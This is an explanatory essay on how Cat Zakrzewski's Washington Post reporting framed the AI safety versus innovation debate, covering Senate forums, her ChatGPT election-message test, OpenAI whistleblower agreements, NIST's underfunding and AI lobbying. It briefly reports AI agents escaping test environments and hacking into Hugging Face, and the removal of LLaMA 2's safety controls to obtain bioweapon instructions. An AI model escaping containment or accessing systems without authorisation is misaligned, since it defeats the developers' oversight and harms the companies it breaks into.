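# How Cat Zakrzewski's reporting framed the AI safety versus innovation debate

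## Zakrzewski's beat and how to read framing in a news story

Cat Zakrzewski is an American journalist who reported on technology policy for The Washington Post from 2018 and joined the paper's White House team in January 2025. Her stories on artificial intelligence (AI) covered a dispute that became prominent in Washington after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Supporters of safety rules want companies to test powerful systems before release and have outsiders check the results. Some of them worry mainly about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others worry mainly about near-term harms such as discrimination, voter deception and job losses. People concerned about innovation fear that early or badly designed rules would slow American firms, burden small ones most and let China take the lead.

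A reporter covering that dispute decides which camp to quote first, which facts to state without a source and which older technology to compare AI to. These choices of facts, voices and comparisons frame the story, shaping what readers take the problem to be. Five framings recur in Zakrzewski's AI coverage: Congress's failure to pass technology law, the industry's money, competition with China, states acting before Washington does, and existential risk alongside near-term harms.

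### Career

Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, announced Zakrzewski's move to the Post in 2018. She had spent two and a half years in San Francisco covering venture capital for The Wall Street Journal. Before that, she had covered tech policy for the news site TechCrunch and interned in Washington for The Boston Globe, where she covered the Massachusetts delegation in Congress. The Post hired her to anchor The Technology 202, a new newsletter on Washington and Silicon Valley, and counted her Silicon Valley sources as an asset.

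In June 2021 the Post's editors announced that Zakrzewski would become a technology policy reporter based in Washington from 26 July (Roush 2021, *Washington Post names Zakrzewski its tech policy reporter*). She held that job through the first two years of the ChatGPT debate. She then moved to the White House team to cover how tech billionaires were shaping the new Trump administration (Roush 2025, *Zakrzewski joining Washington Post White House team*).

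These notices describe the beat in similar terms. In 2018 it already included "the challenge that governments face in keeping pace with new technologies". The editors' 2021 announcement described a "collision course between Silicon Valley and Washington" and the capital's "flailing efforts" on privacy and unequal access to the internet. The 2025 notice credited her with exposing the limits of government attempts to regulate new technologies and the secretive ways tech companies used their influence. The idea that government cannot keep up with technology was therefore part of her assignment four years before ChatGPT existed. When the same idea appears in an AI story from 2023, it comes partly from the beat and the editors who defined it.

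The January 2025 notice is the latest confirmation of Zakrzewski's position, and it is uncertain whether she still works on the White House team. Bloomberg's *Washington Post CEO Quits After Cuts That Led to Bezos Backlash* (2026) reported that the Post laid off several hundred people in early February 2026. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) named some of the journalists who lost their jobs, including Caroline O'Donovan, who had covered Amazon.

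### The stories

Four of her AI stories carry her byline alone:

- July 2023: *FTC investigates OpenAI over data leak and ChatGPT's inaccuracy*, on an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.
- August 2023: *ChatGPT breaks its own rules on political messages*, on OpenAI's limits on campaign use of its chatbot.
- March 2024: *This agency is tasked with keeping AI safe. Its offices are crumbling*, on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes tests and guidance for AI safety.
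- July 2024: *Trump allies draft AI order to launch 'Manhattan Projects' for defense*, on a plan for a second Trump administration.

Subscribers can read all four stories at the Post. Readers without a subscription can find two of them on trade sites. Data Center Knowledge republished the NIST story as *This Agency Is Tasked With Keeping AI Safe. Its Offices Are Crumbling*, and ITPro Today republished the story on the draft order. For the two stories from 2023, they can listen to Zakrzewski's short summaries on a September 2023 podcast.

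The open copies of *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) credit it differently. ITPro Today lists The Washington Post where a reporter's name would normally appear. A blog on AI in higher education reposted the article's opening with a fuller credit that names Zakrzewski (2024). Someone who saw only the ITPro Today copy could not tell from it who wrote the article.

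The Post also covered the large public events of 2023, such as the May Senate hearing where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. Newspapers tend to send several reporters to such events, so the stories have several bylines. When Zakrzewski shares a byline, the story is as much her colleagues' work as hers.

### What framing is

The political scientist Robert Entman gave the standard definition in a 1993 paper, *Framing*. He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. The selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it, or tying it to a symbol the audience already knows.

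Entman illustrated framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme, although only the wording had changed.

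The effect of a frame is harder to isolate in news stories. An article on how many jobs AI might destroy and one on how many companies it might create differ in their facts as well as their wording. Entman also located frames in several places, including the writer's mind, the text, the reader's mind and the surrounding culture. A close reading of news stories gives direct evidence only about the text. Finding out how readers took a story would require surveys or experiments.

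### Four features to look for

A news story's framing is clearest in four features. The invented examples below all concern a program that reads medical scans.

The first feature is what the reporter states without attributing it to anyone, which journalists call the reporter's own voice. When a reporter writes "The state has no inspector who understands the software" without citing a source, readers take it as settled fact and see weak oversight as a problem before anyone has argued that it is. Adding "according to a patients' group" would tell them only that the group thinks so. Of the four features, this one reveals the most about the reporter and the editors, because they have vouched for the claim themselves.

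Quotation works differently, since the reporter vouches only that somebody said the words. A story might quote the founder of a nine-person start-up saying, "This bill would put us out of business." A reader who hears only from the founder will judge the bill by its effect on small firms. A patient whose scan an AI program had misread would give the reader another way to judge it. The framing also depends on how many people speak for each side, who gets to reply to whom, and who has the last word. Counting quotations can mislead, though, because a reporter may quote someone at length to show that they are wrong.

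Order matters because news writers put what they judge most important at the top, and many readers never reach the end. A story might include the sentence "The program, which has misread 40 scans, will arrive in every clinic in the state by spring." The same sentence makes the rollout look reckless in the opening paragraph but reads as a caveat twenty paragraphs down, after an account of shorter waiting times.

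The fourth feature is what the story compares AI with. A story might say, "Lawmakers want to license the program much as they license elevators." This suggests a routine inspection to which nobody objects, whereas a comparison with the printing press would make the same licence look like censorship. Comparisons are powerful in a debate about rules because they often suggest a remedy. A CNN report on Washington's attempts to regulate AI compared testing AI models to working with new viruses and radioactive material, where established laws and protocols keep people safe, and observed that AI testing has no equivalent standards yet. The comparison makes the absence of standards look like a gap that somebody ought to fill. The same report quoted Joshua Saxe, until recently Meta's senior technical expert on AI security, who said the moment "feels like early COVID". Both comparisons favour the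 case for safety rules, but the pandemic comparison is Saxe's opinion, while CNN made the laboratory comparison in its own voice and is responsible for it.

### Limits

Editors usually write the headlines, so Zakrzewski may have had no part in choosing the word "crumbling" for the NIST story, though it may be the most memorable part of the piece. Editors also cut, reorder and rewrite the text, so even a story with one byline is partly the work of other people. When a story has three bylines, an outsider cannot tell who wrote which sentence. Claims about framing are therefore safest when they are about the published story.

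Summaries by other outlets need even more care, because each adds its own frame. Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, retold the NIST story and introduced the agency as "President Joe Biden's", with the job of "overseeing" the regulation of AI. NIST writes tests and guidance, but it doesn't regulate anyone or oversee regulation. In the line under its headline, Data Center Knowledge attributed the trouble to "budget constraints" and did not mention a president. A reader who knew the story only from one of these versions could easily mistake its emphasis for the Post's. Summaries are fairly good evidence of what a story reported, but poor evidence of its tone, order or wording.

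A news reporter's framing is also different from a declared opinion. A columnist who thinks Congress has failed on technology will say so, but a reporter who mentions the failure in a story's third paragraph may be giving background that every reporter on the beat includes, or following the line of questioning at the hearing. Some of the framing comes from the event being covered. If senators invite mostly chief executives to a meeting, an accurate account of it will be mostly about them. Even when Zakrzewski quotes people often, the opinions they express are theirs, not hers.

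Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the Post and is one of the tech billionaires whose influence Zakrzewski's 2025 brief covered. Readers also have reason, then, to look closely at how the paper treats Amazon and its competitors, but his ownership is not evidence that any particular sentence is biased.

### The podcast

The fullest record of Zakrzewski explaining the AI debate in her own words is a podcast interview of about half an hour, published on 5 September 2023, the week Congress returned from its summer recess. It was the third episode of a series by Washington AI Network (2023), which describes itself as a bipartisan forum on AI policy. The interviewer was Tammy Haddad, the network's founder and a former colleague of Zakrzewski's at the Post. On 13 September, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, would open the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings on AI, with the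 heads of the largest technology companies and with labour and civil rights leaders. The meetings were closed to reporters, and during the interview Zakrzewski asked any Schumer aides who were listening to change that.

The interview avoids some of the problems of the printed stories, because no editor wrote a headline for Zakrzewski's answers, no colleague shared the byline, and she chose her own order and comparisons. But the host sets most of an interview's frame. Haddad opened by listing how long government had taken to regulate earlier technologies, from 30 years for phones down to five for television, which made slow government the theme before Zakrzewski spoke. Much of what she then said described other people's positions, attributed less carefully than in print. For instance, when she explained that lawmakers feared falling behind China, she was describing their argument, which does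 not show that she shared the fear.

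## Reports from Congress: failed tech laws and two kinds of AI risk

The first AI Insight Forum met on 13 September 2023. The Post's report on it combines two of the recurring framings, Congress's failure to pass technology law and existential risk alongside near-term harms. The Portland Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, carries a 34-paragraph text with no byline. An excerpt on the Media Institute's website credits Zakrzewski, Lima and DiMolfetta (2023), and a note at the end of the Maine copy adds four contributors. The opening of the Maine copy calls the meeting "historic" and the excerpt's opening does not, which is a reason not to infer much from a single adjective.

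### Five years without a law

The reporters opened the story by writing that powerful tech leaders, including Elon Musk of Tesla and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, had "expressed unanimous agreement that the government needs to intervene". In the next paragraph, they wrote that there was little apparent consensus on what a law should look like, while companies forged ahead in an "arms race". Schumer told reporters he thought this was the hardest thing senators had ever undertaken, and his remarks made clear that a legislative framework was at least months away.

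In the fifth paragraph, the reporters say in their own voice that Congress had not produced "a single comprehensive law" on privacy, social media or competition in the past five years, despite many hearings at which its members grilled tech executives. The statement is accurate, but only because of the word "comprehensive". Congress had passed narrower technology laws in that time, and Zakrzewski mentioned one on the podcast, a 2020 act that set up a federal office for AI. She had also been covering Washington for about five years.

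A reader who has just learned of the unanimous agreement now has reason to discount it. Congress had also held hearings on social media, with famous witnesses and anger in both parties, but had passed no comprehensive law. In the Associated Press (AP) report of the same forum, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) wrote that Schumer thought AI was so difficult because it is technically complicated, keeps changing and affects the whole world. The Post's five-year record suggests that the problem is Congress instead, because lawmakers had also failed to legislate on privacy and competition, which are old subjects. In the next paragraph, the Post's reporters wrote that partisan battles, lobbying and competing priorities had bogged down the earlier attempts.

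This framing favours the case for safety rules. It measures Congress by laws passed, so a year without a law counts as a failure. Someone who thinks early rules would have held back American internet companies could see the same five years as successful restraint, but nobody in the Post's story makes that argument. The reporters also described Congress, without attribution, as "far behind other governments", which assumes that governments should be moving towards regulation. Concern for innovation appears in Zuckerberg's prepared remarks on open models and in some executives' requests for more government funding. No senator in the story argues for caution about legislating, whereas Jalonick and O'Brien quoted Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, who wanted to make sure that Congress did not act "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require".

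Still, the reporters allowed that Congress might succeed this time. Right after the passage on past failures, they quoted Tristan Harris, a prominent advocate of social media regulation, who was "hopeful" and thought lawmakers were willing to "tear up the playbook".

### Where the risks appear

The story mentions several dangers, in this order:

| Paragraph | Danger | Who raises it |
|---|---|---|
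| 6 | Discrimination | Lawmakers, industry and civil rights leaders |
| 13–15 | Instructions for a biological weapon | Harris, with a reply from Zuckerberg |
| 23 | Interference in elections | Lawmakers |
| 31 | Worse jobs, lower pay and lost work | Liz Shuler |
| 32–34 | Errors in models already in use | Deborah Raji |

Harris warned about LLaMA 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. He told the room that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing its safety controls, and that it then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people who spoke to the Post anonymously. Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, later promoted its podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) partly as an account of what it felt like to criticise Meta's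 model in front of Zuckerberg.

Shuler and Raji come at the end. Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, said working people feared that AI would make their jobs worse or eliminate them. Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a good score on the medical school entrance exam did not make OpenAI's GPT-4 fit for medical use, and that someone would have to test it in a healthcare setting, where IBM's Watson had already failed.

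There is only weak evidence that the reporters ranked catastrophic risks above everyday ones. Such a ranking would have put human loss of control over AI near the top of the story, but nobody in the Press Herald copy warns of it. The reporters had material for such a warning, since Musk told reporters on his way out that the question was "one of civilizational risk", as The Independent reported. Cecilia Kang opened her New York Times report with that warning. The Post's story includes a milder remark Musk made as he left, comparing the issue to the old controversy over seat belts. The Press Herald may have printed an early or shortened version, so the omission does not prove that the Post ignored the warning.

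News value explains the order better. Harris and Zuckerberg had a sharp exchange about a specific product in a meeting closed to the press, and the Post got an account of it. Exclusivity alone doesn't explain the order, because Shuler's remarks were also exclusive to the Post but don't appear until paragraph 31. Harris's exchange also had a quarrel and a famous chief executive.

The order still affects the reader. Shuler and Raji appear just after a paragraph about criticism of the guest list, which in early reports included no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers, so their worries can look like the concerns of people Schumer added to balance the room. Raji also answers an argument that no one in the story has made. The reporters wrote that she wanted a "counterweight" to the idea that danger comes from AI "working too well in ways that are hard for its makers to control". But she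 gets the last quotation, in which she says her example "helped ground conversations".

### Altman's first hearing

Four months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to a Senate subcommittee. Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus covered the testimony for the Post, and The Spokesman-Review in Washington state printed their report as *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause ‘harm to the world’*. Altman's main examples in the story were disinformation and emotional manipulation, harms that a chatbot could already cause, although the headline and first paragraph suggest a catastrophe. He also proposed safety standards that would include testing whether models could "go rogue" and act on their own.

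The reporters described the near-term risks in their own voice, writing that AI was "already upending jobs, empowering scams and spreading falsehoods". They attributed the larger dangers to Altman or to the senators, some of whom suggested that AI might be as risky as the atomic bomb. The ordinary reason for this difference is that a reporter can check whether a scam has taken place but not whether a forecast is right. As a result, the story supports the near-term harms more firmly than its headline suggests.

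The reporters also didn't take Altman's warnings entirely at face value. After his opening statements, they used the word "yet" to introduce the fact that OpenAI would keep releasing its technology. They later noted that he had sidestepped a proposal to make companies disclose their training data and dodged a senator's request not to train on artists' copyrighted work without consent. The sharpest criticism in the story came from another witness, Gary Marcus of New York University, though by the end even he vouched for Altman's sincerity.

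This story also covers past failure, but here the senators raised it themselves, regretting their hands-off approach to social media before the 2016 election. The reporters added that Congress had first questioned Zuckerberg in 2018, when Facebook was already a mature company caught in a scandal over the data of 87 million users, and that earlier proposals for an agency to oversee Silicon Valley had "languished". By the September forum, the reporters were making the comparison with social media without a senator's prompting.

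Altman's message later changed. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow American AI.

### Her explanation on the podcast

In the September 2023 interview with Washington AI Network, Zakrzewski gave three reasons why chief executives were cooperating with Congress. They had learned from ignoring Washington during the rise of social media. They expected friendlier rules from Congress than from the European Union. And some of them felt "a real fear" about what they were building and a duty to warn lawmakers. She took that fear to be sincere, but later observed that companies preferred to talk about regulating future systems rather than the products they were already selling. A sincere warning about the future may also be convenient for a company that would rather not discuss its current chatbot.

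Zakrzewski also gave a fuller account of Congress's failures than the printed story did. Congress had put the pandemic and infrastructure ahead of technology bills, she said, and AI was so broad that lawmakers did not know where to start. Other countries had moved much more quickly. A "sharply divided congress" was heading into an election year, and it was unclear whether it could pass anything significant. She thought AI might be different from earlier tech issues because it threatened jobs, so lawmakers could not ignore it when they faced voters. That pressure was plain by the 2026 midterm elections, when 56 percent of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

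### The same framing at other outlets

Like Zakrzewski and her co-authors, Jalonick and O'Brien of the AP judged Congress by its record. They wrote in their ninth paragraph that Congress had a "lackluster track record" on new technology and that the industry had grown "mostly unchecked". Their judgement is harsher than the Post's and harder to check, since "lackluster" is an opinion while the Post's sentence is about which laws exist. They also qualified the day's agreement sooner, writing in their first sentence that the executives "loosely endorsed" regulation. They credited Schumer for the claim that everyone had raised a hand, which the Post's reporters stated as fact although the meeting was mostly closed to the press.

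The AP report covers risk more fully than the Post's story. Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, raised existential dangers during the discussion, according to attendees. But Jalonick and O'Brien wrote that Musk's worries evoked "popular science fiction", and in the next sentence they turned to Raji and "real-world harms already occurring". That wording is a much blunter signal of which kind of risk to take seriously than anything in the Post's.

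The framing was still in use three years later, in the headline of CBS News' September 2026 report *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Reporters who cover technology in Washington habitually use it, so readers can learn little about Zakrzewski in particular from finding it in a story.

### What Congress has done since

The expectation that the framing created has mostly proved correct. Schumer held nine forums. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) wrote in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that these led to a report that emphasised new funding and had little on guardrails. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed, despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the closed-door format, which they had opposed in a letter to Schumer in June 2023. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking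 away from negotiations.

Congress has acted on narrower problems. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, for instance, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But Congress had passed no overall AI regulation when CNN reviewed the subject in 2026 (Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*), and it still had not as of early December.

Congress no longer lacks AI proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. In the Senate, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety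 bill. Kennedy and Hawley had questioned Altman in May 2023, when Kennedy told the witnesses that this was their chance to tell senators "how to get this right".

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027. AI has become an issue in their contest for Senate leader. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is running against Schumer, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained in a letter to both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Reporters were making the same complaint about Congress in 2023.

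But a correct forecast doesn't prove the explanation behind it. Congress may have failed on AI for the reasons it failed on privacy, because Schumer's forums were a poor way to write a law, or because many members did not want one. The failure may also be temporary. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a pro-AI-safety super PAC (a political committee with no limit on its election spending), told Gold to expect major legislation within eight months.

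### When models broke out of tests

Altman's proposal to test whether models might go rogue sounded speculative in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents, as Gold recounted. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety experts thought the OpenAI episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in the company's own policies, at which it has pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this. It said that the pre-release model involved was an internal prototype never intended for release, and that it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

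These cases make it harder to divide AI's dangers into present and future ones. An AI system breaking into a company against its developer's wishes is the kind of danger Raji wanted to steer the forum away from, and it has now happened to real companies. The causes were partly mundane. Experts told Gold that security during testing had often lagged, and Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had connected its supposedly simulated tests to the internet. Careless deployment, which Raji had focused on, helped cause the loss of control she had contrasted with it. Harris's 2023 example had already combined present and future dangers, since anyone could download the model but the attack he feared was hypothetical.

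A break-in at a software company is a far smaller harm than human extinction, and the case for existential risk still rests on arguments about more capable systems. But politicians have begun to discuss the two kinds of risk together. In one paragraph of his letter, Hickenlooper discusses young people's careers, energy bills and farmers' water, then cites experts' warnings of a catastrophic incident, which he places "in the short term".

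## Investigations and tests: industry influence and weak oversight

Zakrzewski's investigations are better evidence of how she and her editors understood the AI debate than her coverage of Senate hearings, where senators choose the subject and the witnesses, because she and her editors had to decide what to investigate. The investigations describe the same imbalance in several places. Companies have the money, the expertise and the rulebooks, while the public bodies that might check on them lack the means to do so.

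### The ChatGPT test

OpenAI banned political campaigns from using ChatGPT when it released the chatbot. In March 2023, it replaced that ban with narrower rules that still barred campaigns from creating material aimed at particular groups of voters. In August, Zakrzewski reported that ChatGPT would write such material almost instantly. In her Washington AI Network interview, she described typing in the requests herself. A blog reposted the text of her story without a byline as The Washington Post's *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023).

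When asked for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump, ChatGPT replied that his policies prioritized economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for families. It listed ten of Biden's policies, including student debt relief, when asked to persuade a city dweller in their 20s to vote for him. Zakrzewski said on the podcast that the chatbot kept producing messages whichever candidate she named, even for lesser offices.

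Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, told the Post in June that the messages broke the company's rules. More than two months later, ChatGPT was still writing them. The finding is unusually solid because anyone could repeat the test, and the company had confirmed the violation and had time to respond.

The test can't show that any campaign had used ChatGPT this way, or that the messages would change votes. Zakrzewski quoted two prompts and did not say how many she had tried. Her statement that OpenAI "for months has not enforced its ban" is also a little too broad. Semafor reported in May 2023 that OpenAI had acted against FiscalNote, a Washington firm that had advertised its use of ChatGPT in lobbying. FiscalNote deleted the lines from its press release. OpenAI had therefore acted on a customer's advertising without blocking such requests in ChatGPT. According to Engadget,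 OpenAI also said in April that it was developing a program to flag requests for large volumes of campaign text, but this might not have caught a reporter asking for one message at a time.

Zakrzewski reported at some length Malfacini's defence that a crude filter would also block harmless work, such as disease-prevention campaigns and marketing for small businesses. OpenAI wanted to stop "scaled uses", such as emailing 100,000 different messages to 100,000 voters, but still let a candidate polish a speech. Zakrzewski added in her own voice that the tools could help small campaigns reach voters and test messages cheaply. Both points support the case against heavy rules.

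But the story ends with a warning from Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard, that no single company could write the rules for AI in elections because so many other models were appearing. By then the reader knows that Congress had passed no law on the subject and that members of the Federal Election Commission doubted their authority to act, so better enforcement at OpenAI no longer looks like enough.

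Zakrzewski made a similar argument on the podcast about the hidden watermarks that can identify AI-generated images. Large companies had promised the White House they would work on them, but many start-ups had not. She said there was no way to ensure a common standard unless federal regulators stepped in. This narrow claim is one of the few in which she presents a need for federal action as her own view. She also said that simple tricks, such as flipping an image, often defeat a watermark.

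### OpenAI's staff agreements

If companies write and enforce their own rules, outsiders depend on employees to tell them when something has gone wrong. In July 2024, Verma, Zakrzewski and Tiku reported in *OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say* that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. An excerpt on an education blog confirms the three bylines. A full text without them circulates as The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

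The reporters had a seven-page letter from the whistleblowers to the SEC's chairman. In it, the whistleblowers accused OpenAI of making staff waive their right to federal whistleblower payments and requiring them to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They wanted the SEC to inspect every such agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make the company tell past and current staff about their rights.

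The letter is good evidence of what the whistleblowers alleged but much weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the law. The reporters generally kept to that distinction, attributing the accusations to the letter or to Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, and writing that they could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation. They also disclosed that the letter had come from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and showed that he had a position in the dispute by quoting him saying that the agreements must change.

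OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement did not directly address the alleged consent requirement. In response to a separate Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of a new model, another spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful for its teams.

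The story's first sentence describes a grave danger to humanity, which the reporters attribute to the complaint. Most of their comparisons are more ordinary, such as agreements that hid sexual misconduct during the #MeToo movement, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and a lawyer who won $27 million for Google employees in a dispute over confidentiality terms. A reader who doubts that AI threatens humanity can still recognise a company trying to keep its staff quiet.

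The reporters wrote, without attributing the claim to a source, that American AI companies were "largely operating in a legal vacuum". This is the story's boldest and least supported claim. There was no general AI law, but existing laws still applied. The complaint relied on securities law, and a year earlier Zakrzewski had reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI under consumer-protection law.

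### NIST's leaking laboratories

In March 2024, Zakrzewski reported on conditions at NIST, the agency that was supposed to test AI for the government. President Biden's executive order on AI had given NIST much of the work of making the technology safe, including guidelines for evaluating what AI systems can do. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people for the story, including current and former NIST employees and administration officials, some of them anonymously. According to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation, they described black mould, floods, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet and too few staff at the campuses in Maryland and Colorado.

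Two former officials gave the most vivid testimony. James Fekete, who had led a materials division, said his staff covered a microscope with a tarpaulin when they expected rain. Kent Rochford, a former acting director, remembered a bucket under a leak in the roof and dust blowing in through windows that did not seal. Both men left NIST in 2018, so they were describing conditions from about six years earlier.

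A National Academies study, covered by the American Institute of Physics, provided independent evidence that the problems had continued and attributed them to years of insufficient funding. A power failure had destroyed a $6 million electron microscope, and water leaks had destroyed another worth $2.5 million.

The link between the leaks and AI safety is weaker. After the story appeared, the White House referred the Daily Caller to a post saying that none of NIST's AI work took place in the facilities Zakrzewski had described. If that is correct, the mould is evidence that successive governments had neglected the agency, but not that it was spoiling AI tests. Thin staffing and lack of money matter more to AI testing. A Commerce Department spokesman told the Post that NIST was carrying out its duties effectively, but conceded that AI would require more resources in the long term.

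Companies were already supplying some of those resources. Amazon was contributing $5 million in computing to NIST's new AI Safety Institute, and Microsoft was offering teams of engineers. Some people in the AI field worried that the gifts would give the companies influence. The Post was reporting on a possible conflict of interest involving Amazon, which the paper's owner founded. According to the aggregator Best of AI's summary of the story, the institute could get no new funding without an act of Congress. That connects NIST's leaking roof to the legislative failures Zakrzewski and her colleagues had reported in 2023.

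### What became of federal testing

In a March 2026 update, NIST (2026) reported that its building maintenance budget was within the National Academies' recommended range of $120 million to $150 million a year. The agency still had a large shortfall for major renovations and new buildings, for which it had last received funds in 2018.

The AI testers have had a harder time. In February 2025, the Trump administration was preparing to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) judged that the AI Safety Institute was "effectively done for". The institute survived under new names and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.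 Amazon's 2024 gift was worth half of CAISSI's annual allocation.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Its independence is now in question too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and they differ on the details. Critics fear the White House could alter or play down the centre's findings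 to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

In her 2024 story, Zakrzewski anticipated the shortage of money and the worry about industry influence. The story is less useful for understanding the newer problem of control by politicians, who could keep even a well-funded laboratory from publishing an unwelcome result.

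Companies sometimes want a stronger tester. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A CNN report from August 2026 described an industry almost begging for tools to control its technology while officials in Washington fought over who should do the testing. The administration still relies on companies to check themselves. In September, Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. Zakrzewski's ChatGPT test is a small example of how a company's rule can fail when only the company enforces it.

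### Brad Smith and regulatory capture

Some companies asked for a regulator. In May 2023, the Post profiled one of the most prominent advocates, Microsoft president Brad Smith. The profile's byline is unconfirmed, so that piece is not reliable evidence of how Zakrzewski framed the debate, but she did discuss Smith's proposal on the podcast.

In a speech that month, Smith called for safety tests, mandatory disclosure and a new federal agency to license the most advanced AI development (CNN, 2023). His podcast, Tools and Weapons, described the plan as a five-point blueprint for AI policy, law and regulation. OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, had asked for a similar regulator the week before. IBM preferred to have existing agencies do this, since they already understood the industries they oversaw.

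A company may have several reasons to ask for regulation. A 2019 Time profile of Smith reported that some people saw his support for internet rules as a way to slow Microsoft's rivals. An AI licence could also slow rivals, because a company with thousands of lawyers can afford to apply more easily than a start-up can. People who fear for innovation and people who distrust large companies can therefore both oppose it.

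Zakrzewski attributed the warning about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, to civil society advocates. They feared that if one agency oversaw AI, companies would have only that agency to win over. She said herself that the companies had "extremely sophisticated lobbying operations" in Washington, but she left open whether they would capture a single regulator. She also reported a feeling that no existing agency was up to the job, which is the best argument for creating a new one.

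Zakrzewski said executives had come to Washington partly because scandals after the 2016 election had damaged their reputations, making them more willing to attend meetings and take pledges. She pointed out that the pledges were "totally voluntary".

There is still a good case for listening to the companies, because they built the systems and know how they behave. A government that refuses to talk to them will probably write worse rules. Zakrzewski said that one purpose of Schumer's forum was to help senators understand the technology. Her investigations also relied on inside knowledge. Malfacini confirmed that ChatGPT's messages broke the rules, and policymakers told the Post they needed whistleblowers to explain the threats. It is harder to get that knowledge without letting the companies decide what the government hears. Whistleblowers are valuable partly because they don't need the company's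 permission, which is why the agreements at OpenAI mattered.

Smith was still asking for clearer rules three years later. In July 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him describing the government's approach as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

### The growth of AI lobbying

Lobbying has grown greatly since Zakrzewski described those operations. For *Generative Influence*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. In 2020, 1,311 lobbyists worked on these subjects, or 11 percent of all federal lobbyists. In 2025 there were 3,570, or 26 percent. The number hardly changed until 2022 and then rose sharply in 2023, the year of Altman's hearing and Schumer's first forums.

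Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hirings in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce used the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients made up the remaining 18 percent.

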